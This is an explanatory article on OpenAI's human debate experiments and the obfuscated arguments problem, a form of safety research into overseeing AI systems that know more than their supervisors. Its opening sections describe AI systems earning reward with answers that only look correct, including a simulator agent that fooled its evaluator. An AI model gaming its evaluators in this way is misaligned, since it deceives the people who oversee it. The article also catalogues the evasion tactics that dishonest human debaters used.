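# How human debate experiments at OpenAI uncovered the obfuscated arguments problem

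## Why did OpenAI have people debate in place of AI systems?

Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people in all three roles. They ran into the obfuscated arguments problem, which is an obstacle to this training method. A dishonest debater could defend a wrong answer with a long argument that both debaters knew was flawed somewhere, although neither could say where.

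AI systems improve by having their output scored, and the proposal starts from the difficulty of scoring some tasks. In the board game Go, a program can count the points. For tasks without an automatic score, researchers often show the system's behaviour to a person and train the system towards whatever the person rates highly. This works as long as the person can tell good behaviour from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks too big for any one person to judge.

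*Writeup*, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues published in February 2020, was the first report on the human experiments. It illustrates the difficulty with the example of hiring an expert. Suppose a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the physicist's answers look. A plausible answer earns as much as a correct one and takes less work, so the layperson will get lazy and wrong answers. An AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would have the same incentive if it were rewarded according to human ratings. A small version of this had already happened at OpenAI, where a system acting in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip shown to the human evaluator.

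### How debate is meant to work

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to criticise each other's answers. Two copies of a model receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them "said the most useful true thing". That copy wins and the other loses. The copies play this game repeatedly, and each gets better at whatever wins. This method, called self-play, had already produced superhuman Go programs. To save human time, another model learns to predict the judge's verdicts and decides most of the games. After training, the user can take the opening answer without running the debate, because a model trained against a strong critic should open with an answer that would survive criticism.

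Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI safety via debate" makes this claim central but leaves it for experiments to settle. The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater has gone through the beaches, the Alaskan summer or the case for Hawaii.

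A debate deliberately leaves out most of the supporting argument. The full case for an answer is an argument tree, made up of a claim, the subclaims that support it, the subclaims that support those, and so on down to the leaves, which are claims small enough for the judge to assess directly. If every claim rests on two subclaims, a tree twenty levels deep has more than a million leaves, too many for any judge to read. A debate follows a single branch at each level, so the judge has to look at only a few dozen claims.

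Elizabeth Barnes, who ran the human experiments, explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, how a judge can learn about a million leaves from a single path. One debater knows the tree, and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the critic was free to take any path and still ended at a sound leaf, the judge can conclude that there was no flaw to find. This inference depends on how good the critic is at finding flaws. In the twenty-level tree, a critic choosing branches at random would hit a lone bad leaf about once in a million debates, so the judge would learn almost nothing from a sound leaf at the end of the path. Barnes therefore warned against treating a single transcript as proof, since a win is evidence for an answer only if the loser was raising the criticisms that mattered.

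### What a limited judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues backed this intuition with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Computer scientists usually treat such programs as feasible to run. On its own, H can solve problems in the class P. If a model can give H a proposed solution to check, H can also solve problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find.

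If a second model can reply, the test becomes whether there is a statement x by the first model that H still accepts after every possible reply y. With q for the question, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the best play on both sides gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

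Counting prime numbers shows how a judge this weak can settle hard questions. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^1000, a range far too large to check number by number. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one half-count must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, Bob picks again, and after about a thousand rounds they are disagreeing over whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to add and subtract and, at the end, check whether that number is prime. If Alice had given the true total, Bob would have had no winning reply.

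The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime game, Bob needs that power to work out the correct counts, because he has to know which half is wrong at every step. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as analogies, said they did not expect practical machine learning to cover all of PSPACE, and listed more refined theoretical models as future work. Their practical hope was more modest, as Barnes and Christiano explained in *Debate update* in December 2020. A model might have compact concepts of its own that let it solve problems whose full argument would be impossibly long if written in steps a person could follow. Debate would then let it explain only the disputed parts to the judge. The obfuscated arguments problem later led them to call this hope overly optimistic.

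Debate grew out of an older proposal called iterated amplification (often shortened to IDA). In IDA, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, and copies of the current model answer them. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, so each round can take on slightly harder questions than the last. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network, which a person divides into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact. Both methods rely on a tree of subquestions too large for anyone to inspect, but in amplification a human chooses the subquestions, while in debate they are chosen by an opponent looking for the weak point.

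### Putting people in the models' places

Nobody could test debate properly on the models of the time. In their 2018 announcement, *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI's researchers called language modelling "insufficient for this task" and reported an experiment with images instead. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it, six in all, to a third program that acted as judge. One argued for the true digit, and the other had to commit in advance to a false one. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random, while the honest side won 88.9% of the games when the debaters chose them. The result is encouraging about the structure of the game, but it is weak evidence about debates in words, because the debaters could not lie about a pixel and the judge was an image classifier with none of a person's prejudices or lapses of attention.

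Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate proposal, described two ways to study debate in natural language in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). Researchers could have models hold very short debates, perhaps an answer and one objection, or they could keep the debates long and replace the models with people. The first route turned out to be slow. In July 2022 Irving, by then at DeepMind, said in Filan's *16* (2022), another episode of AXRP, that he had still not built full, many-round debates between models.

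Irving and Askell (2019) had already made the case for using human debaters in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, published in February 2019. They argued that much of the uncertainty about debate concerns the judge, who is human whether the debaters are people or AI systems. They expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. Strong judges would follow arguments they could never have thought of themselves, while weak judges would have biases for the debaters to exploit, so the best debaters would be the most misleading. There might be a threshold of ability between the two, and nobody knew which side of it people fall on. With human debaters, social scientists could study that question without any machine learning. Irving and Askell therefore appealed to psychologists, economists, political scientists and others with experience in designing experiments on people, and OpenAI's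 *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) announced that the company was hiring such researchers full time.

Irving and Askell wanted to know whether, for a given task and judge, "the winning debate strategy" is honest. The word "winning" matters because if honesty comes out ahead among randomly chosen debaters, that may only mean that most people are unpractised liars. An early game at OpenAI had this weakness. Two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. But the judge could also force this result by giving each player fifteen seconds to list as many details of the picture as possible. This worked because people find it hard to invent details quickly, which might not be true of an AI system.

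The honest debater did worse in a second informal trial. The debaters argued a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater could not see what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout.

People are a reasonable substitute for models because the rules of a debate create incentives, and human experts respond to incentives too. Barnes and colleagues argued that if some mechanism lets laypeople reliably get helpful answers from human experts, similar mechanisms could train AI systems on work that humans cannot check. If no such mechanism can be found for human experts, superhuman systems will probably be hard to train on open-ended questions as well. The second claim seems stronger than the first, because a more capable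 system should be able to use any trick that people use to beat the rules, while rules that hold up against people may still fail against a better debater.

Starting with debate was also more practical, because a debate needs only two debaters and a judge. Barnes told Filan that acting out an amplification tree of thirty questions takes thirty people, since each of them has to work without knowing the wider context.

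### The Reflection-Humans team

Irving later told Filan that he had hired Barnes at OpenAI to run the human experiments. Her team was called "Reflection-Humans", and its main researchers in the second half of 2019 were Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. Contractors took part in the debates, which were usually about tricky physics problems. In the basic set-up, an honest debater defended the correct answer, a dishonest debater defended a clearly worse one, and a judge who knew less than either debater tried to identify the correct answer.

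Assigning one debater to lie departs from the 2018 debate game, in which both debaters may choose what to defend and may even give the same answer. Irving and colleagues had recommended this assignment for experiments, particularly those with people, who may tell the truth simply because they prefer to. They reasoned that if the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to play as well as possible should end up honest.

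The team ran debates to test its rules. If the honest side won reliably, the team tried harder to find flaws in the rules by using more difficult questions or recruiting outsiders to help. If the honest side lost, the team tried to work out exactly why, wrote a new rule to deal with the problem and started again.

Barnes and colleagues described in advance what would count as a positive or negative result. A positive result would be a set of rules that worked reliably on the hardest questions against the most devious dishonest strategies anyone could think of. This would give researchers a mechanism for training superhuman systems, though they might still be unsure whether the rules would hold against superhuman debaters. A negative result would ideally be a precise problem showing why debate cannot work, at least for some class of questions, but they would also have accepted a single question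 with a dishonest strategy that reliably won on it. Either kind of negative result would be a warning that human evaluators may fail to judge whether a superhuman system's behaviour is correct, helpful or safe.

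## How were the debates run, and what counted as success?

The debates began as a conventional experiment and became a way to find and fix flaws in the rules. In the third quarter of 2019, Barnes and colleagues planned to have two debaters take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, with few rules about what they could write. They would then ask workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to read the transcripts and pick the correct answer.

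The team wanted to compare these judges' accuracy with two baselines. The first was how often people answered correctly before seeing any argument. The second was how often they answered correctly after reading a single explanation, which might support either the right answer or the wrong one. Debates could beat the first baseline just by teaching judges something about the subject. The second was harder to beat because the exchange between the debaters would have to help judges tell a good explanation from a bad one.

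Much of this plan matched the advice in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Irving and Askell had suggested showing judges finished transcripts, so that a human liar's hesitation wouldn't reveal the answer. They also wanted enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically significant results.

The team first worried about the judges. Mechanical Turk workers tried to finish tasks as fast as possible, so the team doubted it could get good data from them, even by screening for ability. It also suspected that judges needed to interact more with the debaters. The team switched to better judges and let them talk to the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Careless judging couldn't explain these failures, so the problem was probably the rules.

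### Why the team aimed for 90%

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater often steered attention away from the flaw in their argument. Barnes and colleagues decided that they could trust debate only if honesty had a large, systematic advantage, so they replaced the statistical comparisons with a much higher standard. By February 2020, their target was for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Less formally, they also wanted dishonest answers to feel fundamentally disadvantaged to the experimenters and participants.

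In principle, a success rate below 90% would be enough. The team told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, so a judge could decide a debate by catching one side in a clear lie. Judges could also accept any claim on which both sides agreed. The team reasoned that if such a judge prefers honesty to every possible dishonest strategy more than half of the time, the best way to win is to be honest. But experimenters can test only the strategies that their own debaters think of. If honesty wins 55% of the debates against those, a slightly better liar might reverse the result. A 90% success rate leaves more room for error, although it would mean little if the liars were clumsy. The informal condition helps with this, because someone who has just tried to defend a wrong answer may be able to tell whether they lost because of the rules or because they argued badly.

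Barnes and colleagues worried that even if the debates met the target, a model might never learn the winning honest strategy in training. A model that starts out dishonest improves by small steps, but a judge who can recognise complete honesty may not reward it for lying a little less.

The new target was also quicker to test, so the team could try out new rules much faster. By a standard calculation, distinguishing a 55% success rate from coin-tossing with reasonable confidence takes nearly 800 independent judgements, while distinguishing a 90% success rate takes only about a dozen. But the new target no longer measured whether a debate helps a judge more than a single explanation does.

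### Choosing the questions

The team tried several kinds of question in 2019. In one task, the debaters argued over a question about a text they could read in full, while the judge saw only limited quotes. The judge has less information than the debaters in this task, but may well understand everything in the quotes. The team settled on physics problems partly because they involve concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. An AI system that knows more than its supervisors will probably use such concepts too, so debate has to cope with them.

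The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles by L. C. Epstein on subjects from mechanics to relativity. The puzzles require careful thought about physical concepts but little mathematics.

One question was whether the water level goes down, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, although people might expect it to go down because the bubble seems to take up room under the water until the air escapes. As the University of Illinois' *Floating Ice* explains for an ordinary ice cube, a floating object displaces its own weight in water.

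Suppose the cube consists of 90 grams of ice and a 20 cubic centimetre air bubble. Ice is less dense than water, so the ice fills about 98 cubic centimetres and the whole cube about 118. The air weighs almost nothing, so the cube displaces 90 grams of water, which is 90 cubic centimetres. The remaining 28 cubic centimetres stick out above the surface. When the ice melts, it becomes 90 grams of water, which exactly fills the space the cube took up below the surface. Without the bubble, the ice would still displace 90 cubic centimetres of water, but only 8 would stick out. The bubble makes the cube float higher but doesn't affect the water level.

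In *Icebergs in Baths*, a thread on Physics Forums, neorich knew the book's answer but argued that the water level should fall slightly, because the air in the bubble has weight and must push the cube down a little until it escapes. Another user replied that this would be true only if the air in the bubble were compressed. The bubble makes the part of the cube above the water larger, and the surrounding air pushes up slightly on this extra volume. If the air inside is as dense as the air outside, this push cancels the weight of the air in the bubble.

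A small change to the puzzle also changes the answer. In the book, one iceberg contains an iron railway spike instead of a bubble, and the water level falls when that iceberg melts. While the ice holds up a 78-gram spike, the spike's weight displaces 78 cubic centimetres of water. Once the spike sinks, it displaces only its own volume, about 10 cubic centimetres. A judge who has learned a rule of thumb from one version can therefore easily go wrong on another.

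Barnes and colleagues looked for questions with six properties:

1. Smart, attentive judges often get the answer wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right. If judges could already answer the question, a correct verdict wouldn't show that the debate had helped.
2. The experimenters understand the problem fairly well, so they can follow which claims are true and how the claims support each other. They could study the solution beforehand, which meant that the problem could still be hard for judges.
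3. There is no simple, decisive argument for the correct answer. The team was more interested in problems that require people to combine several strands of reasoning.
4. The problem doesn't need much formal mathematics. The team was fairly confident that debate would work there and mostly wanted to study fuzzier reasoning.
5. The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not only because they have seen what happens.
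6. Anyone who understands the problem can see that there is clearly one right answer.

A question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, failed because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation for the answer. Slinkies can behave in counterintuitive ways that are clear on video, but an honest debater could only have cited the videos to the judge. The team did not expect debate to work for such claims, because an opponent has no chain of reasoning to examine. Leaving these questions out limited the tests to knowledge that an expert can explain step by step.

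Several other questions seemed promising until the team started to construct dishonest arguments for them. The team then noticed that these questions left out some detail, and that there was a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer. If an honest debater lost on such a question, the question itself might be the cause. The team hoped to fix most of these problems by changing the set-up so that only one answer was correct.

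Irving and Askell had listed their own requirements in February 2019. They also wanted questions with a known true answer and a plausible false one, but they added a large supply of questions and, ideally, realistic tasks in areas such as science and ethics. Barnes and colleagues preferred "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", because such questions made it easier to isolate the cause of a failure.

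### Looking for failures

In the fourth quarter of 2019, the team settled into a routine of running debates and rewriting the rules after each failure. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this, and described it as fiddling around with people pretending to be the models. Before adopting a new rule, the team checked that it didn't create an obvious new problem and worked out how human debaters could use it.

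Fixing one problem often exposed another. Dishonest debaters evaded questions in the free-text debates, so the team made debaters pick one disputed claim and argue only about that. Dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguous words. Barnes told Filan that each time, the team had to decide whether changing the rules could solve the problem or whether it was fundamental.

At this stage the team did most of the testing itself, because the rules still had flaws that were easy to find. In one debate, Barnes played both debaters. This is a reasonable way to look for loopholes, because a single debate can reveal a loophole and a person playing both sides knows exactly what each debater understands. But it can't show how often an honest debater would beat a determined opponent.

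### Testing with outsiders in 2020

By August 2020, the team had a set of debate rules and wanted other people to attack them. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for volunteers to play the dishonest debater against trained honest debaters. The team believed that the debater who started with the better answer should win, as long as they understood why it was good and had practised the honest strategy a bit. Barnes wanted volunteers who were good at physics, very good at argument and deception, and convinced that some dishonest strategy ought to win. They were expected to be adversarial in the debates but cooperative in working out the rules of the experiment.

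The same notice offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. It offered dishonest debaters no pay, although Barnes asked anyone who would take part for pay or prizes to get in touch. The honest debaters would therefore have had more practice than many of their opponents, which makes an honest win harder to interpret.

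Barnes planned to begin with a small pilot because she expected to find flaws in the experimental set-up unrelated to debate itself. If the team fixed those and still found no problem with the debate rules, it would probably make the test harder by bringing in more people or offering prizes for dishonest wins. The debates now ran on a web interface that William Saunders had built. Most of the questions were harder ones from the first few sections of *Thinking Physics*, and the team had added a few puzzles and paradoxes from probability and statistics.

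Judges again came from Mechanical Turk but had a much smaller task than in the original plan. They had five minutes to judge the final round, in which the debaters argued over one narrow claim, and the winner of that round won the whole debate. This tested the proposal more directly than an hour-long discussion with a very able judge, because debate is meant to reduce a hard question to something a person can settle quickly.

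Judge quality remained a problem. Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020 that they had got poor judgements from workers recruited through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies. This seemed to be at least partly because the workers weren't paying attention or lacked critical reasoning skills. The researchers therefore wrote a short screening test with five critical reasoning questions and a physics quiz much easier than the debate problems. They accepted only people who answered all five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one of the physics problems wrong.

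The screening test selected judges who could follow an argument carefully but still needed the debaters' help. It turned away people who knew too much physics, because a judge who could solve the problem alone would reach the right verdict however badly the debate went. Any success with these judges would apply to carefully chosen people and not to the general public, but that would be enough for a developer who can also choose its judges.

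Barnes and Christiano also introduced a "question-definer", who settled what the original problem meant. Debaters were sometimes unsure which assumptions they could make, and even a long explanation of the problem could leave such doubts. In the ice cube problem, for example, a debater might want to know whether the air in the bubble is at normal pressure. The researchers didn't want debaters to spend the debate arguing about definitions, so debaters could ask the question-definer and treat the replies as final.

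The question-definer saw only these questions, not the debate. They could read other problems from the same set to learn the usual simplifications. But they couldn't see the answer to the problem being debated, and they were supposed to know no more physics than a judge, because someone who knew the answer might have given it away while clarifying the wording. The question-definer couldn't decide what the debaters meant by their own statements, so a dishonest debater could still be vague about those.

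## How did dishonest debaters escape criticism, and what did the new rules change?

Debate can expose a wrong answer only if the honest debater can keep attention on the flaw until the judge sees it. In the free-text debates of 2019, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters could prevent this by ignoring a question, pretending to misunderstand it or complaining that it was too vague to answer. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. The debaters often repeated slightly different versions of their most convincing point instead of narrowing the debate to one disagreement.

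In one debate about melting icebergs, just after reaching agreement with the opponent on one point, the honest debater asked about ice that had frozen unevenly. Would the water level still stay the same after melting, no matter how the ice's density varied from place to place? The dishonest debater replied by asking what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for A and W when their densities were different. The letters presumably stand for air and water, since the original puzzle, as neorich described it, also has an iceberg with a pocket of unfrozen water, which leaves the water level unchanged too.

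Barnes and colleagues say that the dishonest debater was pretending not to understand in order to stall, and added the new question to take control of the debate. A direct answer would have made the debater's position harder to defend. An iceberg with an air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density, so "yes" would have come close to conceding that the bubble makes no difference. "No" would have required the debater to explain why the arrangement of the ice matters.

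The request for clarification was also irrelevant, because the answer depends on how much the floating ice weighs, not on whether the overall density stays constant. But a judge who doesn't know this can't tell the request from a sensible one, and honest debaters sometimes need to ask what a question means too. The counter-question made things worse by suggesting that density should decide the answer. The honest debater now had to clarify the old question, answer the new one and persuade the judge that the opponent still needed to reply.

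Barnes told Filan that a judge with better reading comprehension wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose two physicists discuss something the listener doesn't understand at all, and each says the other has made a mistake. Even a listener who follows their words closely won't know whose mistake to look into. This may be why switching to better judges hadn't been enough.

### Misleading frameworks

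Dishonest debaters could also mislead the judge without saying anything false. They broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made true claims that led to the wrong answer within that framework.

With the ice cube, for example, a dishonest debater could say that the air bubble takes up 20 cubic centimetres below the surface, that the air escapes when the ice melts, and that it then takes up no room in the water. These claims are all true if the bubble sits below the waterline, and they suggest that the water level falls. But the debater has left out the ice above the surface. If the cube contains 90 grams of ice, the part above the surface melts into about 26 cubic centimetres of water, while the ice below shrinks by about 6 as it melts. The difference of 20 exactly replaces the lost air, so the water level stays the same.

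An honest debater who checks the dishonest claims one by one will find nothing wrong with them, so the debater has to persuade the judge to think about the problem differently, for example by comparing weights. Barnes and colleagues noticed that the honest side did worse when it could only attack a compelling dishonest case than when it presented its own case.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worried about a similar imbalance. In policy debate, a form of competitive debating for students, attacking and defending are known to be unequal tasks, as are building a case and tearing one down. The team also worried that speaking first or last might give a debater an advantage. It therefore looked for a format in which the debaters move at the same time, and each makes a positive case and can attack the other's.

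### The structured format

The team considered formal styles of argument and rules that made debaters commit to their claims in advance. By February 2020, it had settled on a format built around recursion, which means choosing one disputed claim and making it the whole subject of the next round. At the start of each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round then goes as follows:

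1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, using two to four supporting claims. Each argument can be at most 250 characters long, including the claim or objection that it supports.
2. Both debaters write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and with a total of 250 characters each. They can object to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. Debaters should challenge an objection only if they are willing to let the whole debate depend on it.
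4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

A depth limit caps the number of rounds. When the debate reaches the limit, or when no challenged objections remain, the judge decides whether the final claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection added. The judge can read the earlier rounds to understand the final claims, but has to decide who won the last round.

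The new rules make evasion much harder. A debater can no longer ignore an objection, because they must either accept it or risk having to defend their position against it for the rest of the debate. They can't change the subject with a counter-question either, because the next round covers only the chosen claim and objection. Because both sides write their arguments at the same time, neither can set the framework before the other has presented a case.

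The character limits also limit how much the judge has to read. Both sides' arguments and objections total at most 1,000 characters per round, or roughly 170 words. A judge could read the final round in about a minute, and even a ten-round debate in seven or eight minutes, within the team's ten-minute limit. To save space, debaters could number a piece of text and refer to it by that number in later arguments.

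The February rules didn't specify how to choose between several challenged objections, so for the time being the team let the dishonest debater choose. This was a deliberately hard test, because the honest debater had to be ready to win on any point they had refused to concede.

The team also hadn't worked out what a judge should infer from a concession. If a debate ended early because no challenged objections were left, the team told the judge to assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded objection if it had been debated, and that there were no other obvious objections they would have accepted. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was wrong, because debaters also have tactical reasons to raise and concede objections.

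Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. A bad objection that the judge would accept 20% of the time is worth raising, because a debate about it would double their chance. The honest debater would have an 80% chance of winning if they challenged the objection. If they would have an 85% chance after conceding, they should concede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection. The meaning of a concession therefore depends on the debaters' tactics, which in turn depend on how the judge will interpret a concession.

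### A debate about prime numbers

Barnes and colleagues illustrated the format with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The correct answer is eight, but the dishonest debater claims there are nine.

| Round | Dishonest claim | Honest objection | The actual primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 | 2, 3, 5, 7 |
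| 3 | There are 2 primes "between" 5 and 10 | There is only 1 | 7 |

To defend a total of nine, the dishonest debater has to divide it between parts of the range, for example by claiming five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The count for the upper half is right, so the honest debater objects to the count for the lower half. The debate moves on to that claim, and the dishonest debater can no longer help their case by talking about the upper half.

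The dishonest debater now needs to find five primes up to 10. They can truthfully say that there are three up to 5, which leaves two to find "between 5 and 10". The word "between" might or might not include 5. If it does, the range contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, 7 is the only prime in the range.

The cross-examination rule lets debaters question an earlier copy of their opponent. The honest debater uses it to ask which meaning the opponent intended. The copy answers that the range includes numbers greater than 5, up to and including 10, so the honest debater can object that it contains only one prime. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two counts don't add up to five different primes.

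The judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10 and doesn't need to know how many primes there are up to 20. The honest debater has to object to the right claim in every round, which is easy here because anyone can count the primes in each part of the range.

### True claims with a false implication

The team kept this basic structure in 2020 but continued to change the details, with help from Joe Collman on the structured rules. By August, Barnes was describing the rules as "somewhat complicated". In December, Barnes and Christiano listed the problems that had come up and the fix for each. They supported most of the fixes by reasoning about the debaters' incentives and didn't compare how often honesty won before and after each change.

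One of these problems was a new version of the misleading framework. When a round has to continue with one of the opponent's claims, a dishonest debater can make sure every claim is true. In the ice cube example, the honest debater would have to choose one of the claims about the bubble's size, the escaping air and the space the air takes up, and would lose on any of them, even though the dishonest debater's conclusion is wrong.

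Barnes and Christiano's solution was to add a "meta-debate question" to every argument. It asks which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. If the dishonest claims are true but don't support the dishonest answer, the honest debater can make this question the subject of the next round. In the ice cube debate, they could then point out that their opponent had left out the ice above the surface.

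The February rules already allowed debaters to object to the structure of an argument. The meta-debate question gave them a standard place to do so in every round. It also meant that some debates ended with the judge deciding what follows from a set of facts, which may be harder for a layperson than checking one of the facts.

In her interview with Filan, Barnes suggested further protections against misleading rhetoric. Debaters could argue about whether a claim relied on a dubious persuasive trick, separate monitors could watch for anything suspicious, and organisers could ban certain kinds of argument, such as political appeals. She thought people were too quick to dismiss debate because political debates are so bad, when nobody had tried very hard to design rules that favour the truth.

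### Better answers instead of true claims

Debaters could also get stuck on what it means for a claim to be true, turning the debate into an argument about language. Barnes and Christiano gave the example of "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so it is unclear whether the sentence is false or has no truth value.

The team therefore had debaters argue about which of two answers to a question was better. If the question is whether the King of France is bald, "France has no king" is a better answer than "yes" or "no", and the judge doesn't need a theory of truth to see this. In each round, both debaters now asked and answered several subquestions, and each could propose different answers to the other's subquestions. The next round could then be about any subquestion they had answered differently.

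Comparing answers also makes it harder to win by quibbling. If the air in the ice cube's bubble were slightly compressed, the water level would fall by a tiny amount when the ice melted. A dishonest debater who had claimed that the level rises could then object that "it stays the same" is not strictly true. But the judge only has to decide which answer is better, and "it stays the same" is still better than "it rises".

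### Paying to choose the next subject

Barnes told Filan that the judge is badly placed to decide which disagreement the next round should be about, because until they have seen the rest of the argument, they can only guess which debater has made a mistake. The debaters know more, so the rules should make use of their knowledge, but the dishonest debater has no reason to choose helpfully.

One option was to select a debater at random each round to choose the next question. The dishonest debater could then return to the same question whenever they were selected, so a debate could go on forever without reaching anything the judge could understand. Barnes considered this as serious as a dishonest win, because a training method in which most debates end in a draw would be useless.

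The team's solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater gives up the points and chooses. If both are, one of them is picked at random.

Suppose a debater gains 5 points for exposing a clear mistake and loses 0.1 points for each choice. An honest debater who knows of a mistake ten levels down can make all ten choices, losing 1 point, and still finish 4 points ahead. A dishonest debater can make the same number of choices, but won't recover the lost point if the honest argument contains no mistake. Asking the same question repeatedly only increases the loss.

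The payments therefore favour whoever knows where a real mistake is. An honest debater who knows only that there is a mistake somewhere might pay ten times and still end up in the wrong part of the argument. Barnes thought ordinary discussions might also benefit from letting participants choose what to focus on, since they may know better than their listeners which part of an argument is worth pursuing. But she doubted politicians would agree to replace a televised debate with a game that has so many rules.

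### Scoring claims about probability

Even an honest expert is often unsure, so debaters need to be able to answer with probabilities. But if the judge simply picks a winner, debaters are rewarded for overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out to be true, the dishonest debater's answer seems better because it was more confident. The dishonest debater therefore wins 98% of the time, and a model trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate.

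Barnes and Christiano replaced wins and losses with a proper scoring rule, under which people score best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. Each debater receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The difference between the two scores measures how strongly the outcome supports one debater's prediction over the other's.

If the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999 / 0.98), or about 0.02 points, on the honest debater. If it is false, the honest debater had given that outcome a probability of 2%, while the dishonest debater had given it only 0.01%. The dishonest debater then loses ln(0.02 / 0.0001), or about 5.3 points. The average result of exaggerating is

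0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09.

Over fifty such claims, the dishonest debater would typically gain about 1 point in total on the 49 true ones and lose 5.3 on the false one. They would win almost every comparison but still have the lower score. Barnes and Christiano therefore proposed training debaters to maximise their average score instead of their chance of winning.

In a debate, the judge's verdict has to stand in for the outcome, so the penalty for exaggerating depends on the judge recognising false claims. With these numbers, exaggeration would benefit a debater only if the judge wrongly accepted more than about four in five false claims. But the scoring rule trains debaters to predict the judge's verdict, so giving the correct probability earns the best score only if the judge is reliable.

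The scoring rule also limits how many points the team could deduct for choosing the next subject. In this example, the honest debater can expect to gain only about 0.09 points by having the judge settle the claim. If the team deducted 0.1 points for each choice, as in the earlier illustration, the honest debater would expect to lose points overall by choosing even once, and the exaggeration might go unchallenged.

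### Claims that depend on each other

Giving each claim its own probability can misrepresent what a debater knows. Barnes and Christiano considered a dishonest argument based on two claims, A and B, which together would show that the honest answer is wrong. The honest debater is confident in their own answer for other reasons, so they know A and B can't both be true, but they don't know which is false.

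This could happen in the prime number debate if the honest debater had reliable evidence that there are eight primes up to 20 but hadn't counted the primes in each half. The dishonest debater says that there are five up to 10 (claim A) and four from 11 to 20 (claim B). The honest debater knows that at least one claim is wrong but not which, so they might give each a 50% chance of being true. If the judge treats the claims as independent, this implies a 25% chance that both are true and that there are nine primes. The honest debater would then seem to have conceded something they know to be false.

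Barnes and Christiano solved this by requiring that, when one debater asks a series of questions, both debaters answer each one on the assumption that the questioner's previous answers were correct. The honest debater can still say that A has a 50% chance of being true, but for B they have to assume that there are five primes up to 10. With a total of eight, that would leave only three for the upper half, so they give B a probability of 0%. The chance that both claims are true is now correctly 0.5 × 0 = 0.

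Conditioning lets the honest debater express a definite disagreement without knowing which claim is false, but it depends on the earlier answers keeping the same meaning. If the dishonest debater could later say that "up to 10" had meant "below 10" in one claim and "10 or below" in the other, the honest debater's probability for B would be based on an assumption the opponent no longer accepted.

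## How did cross-examination deal with ambiguous words?

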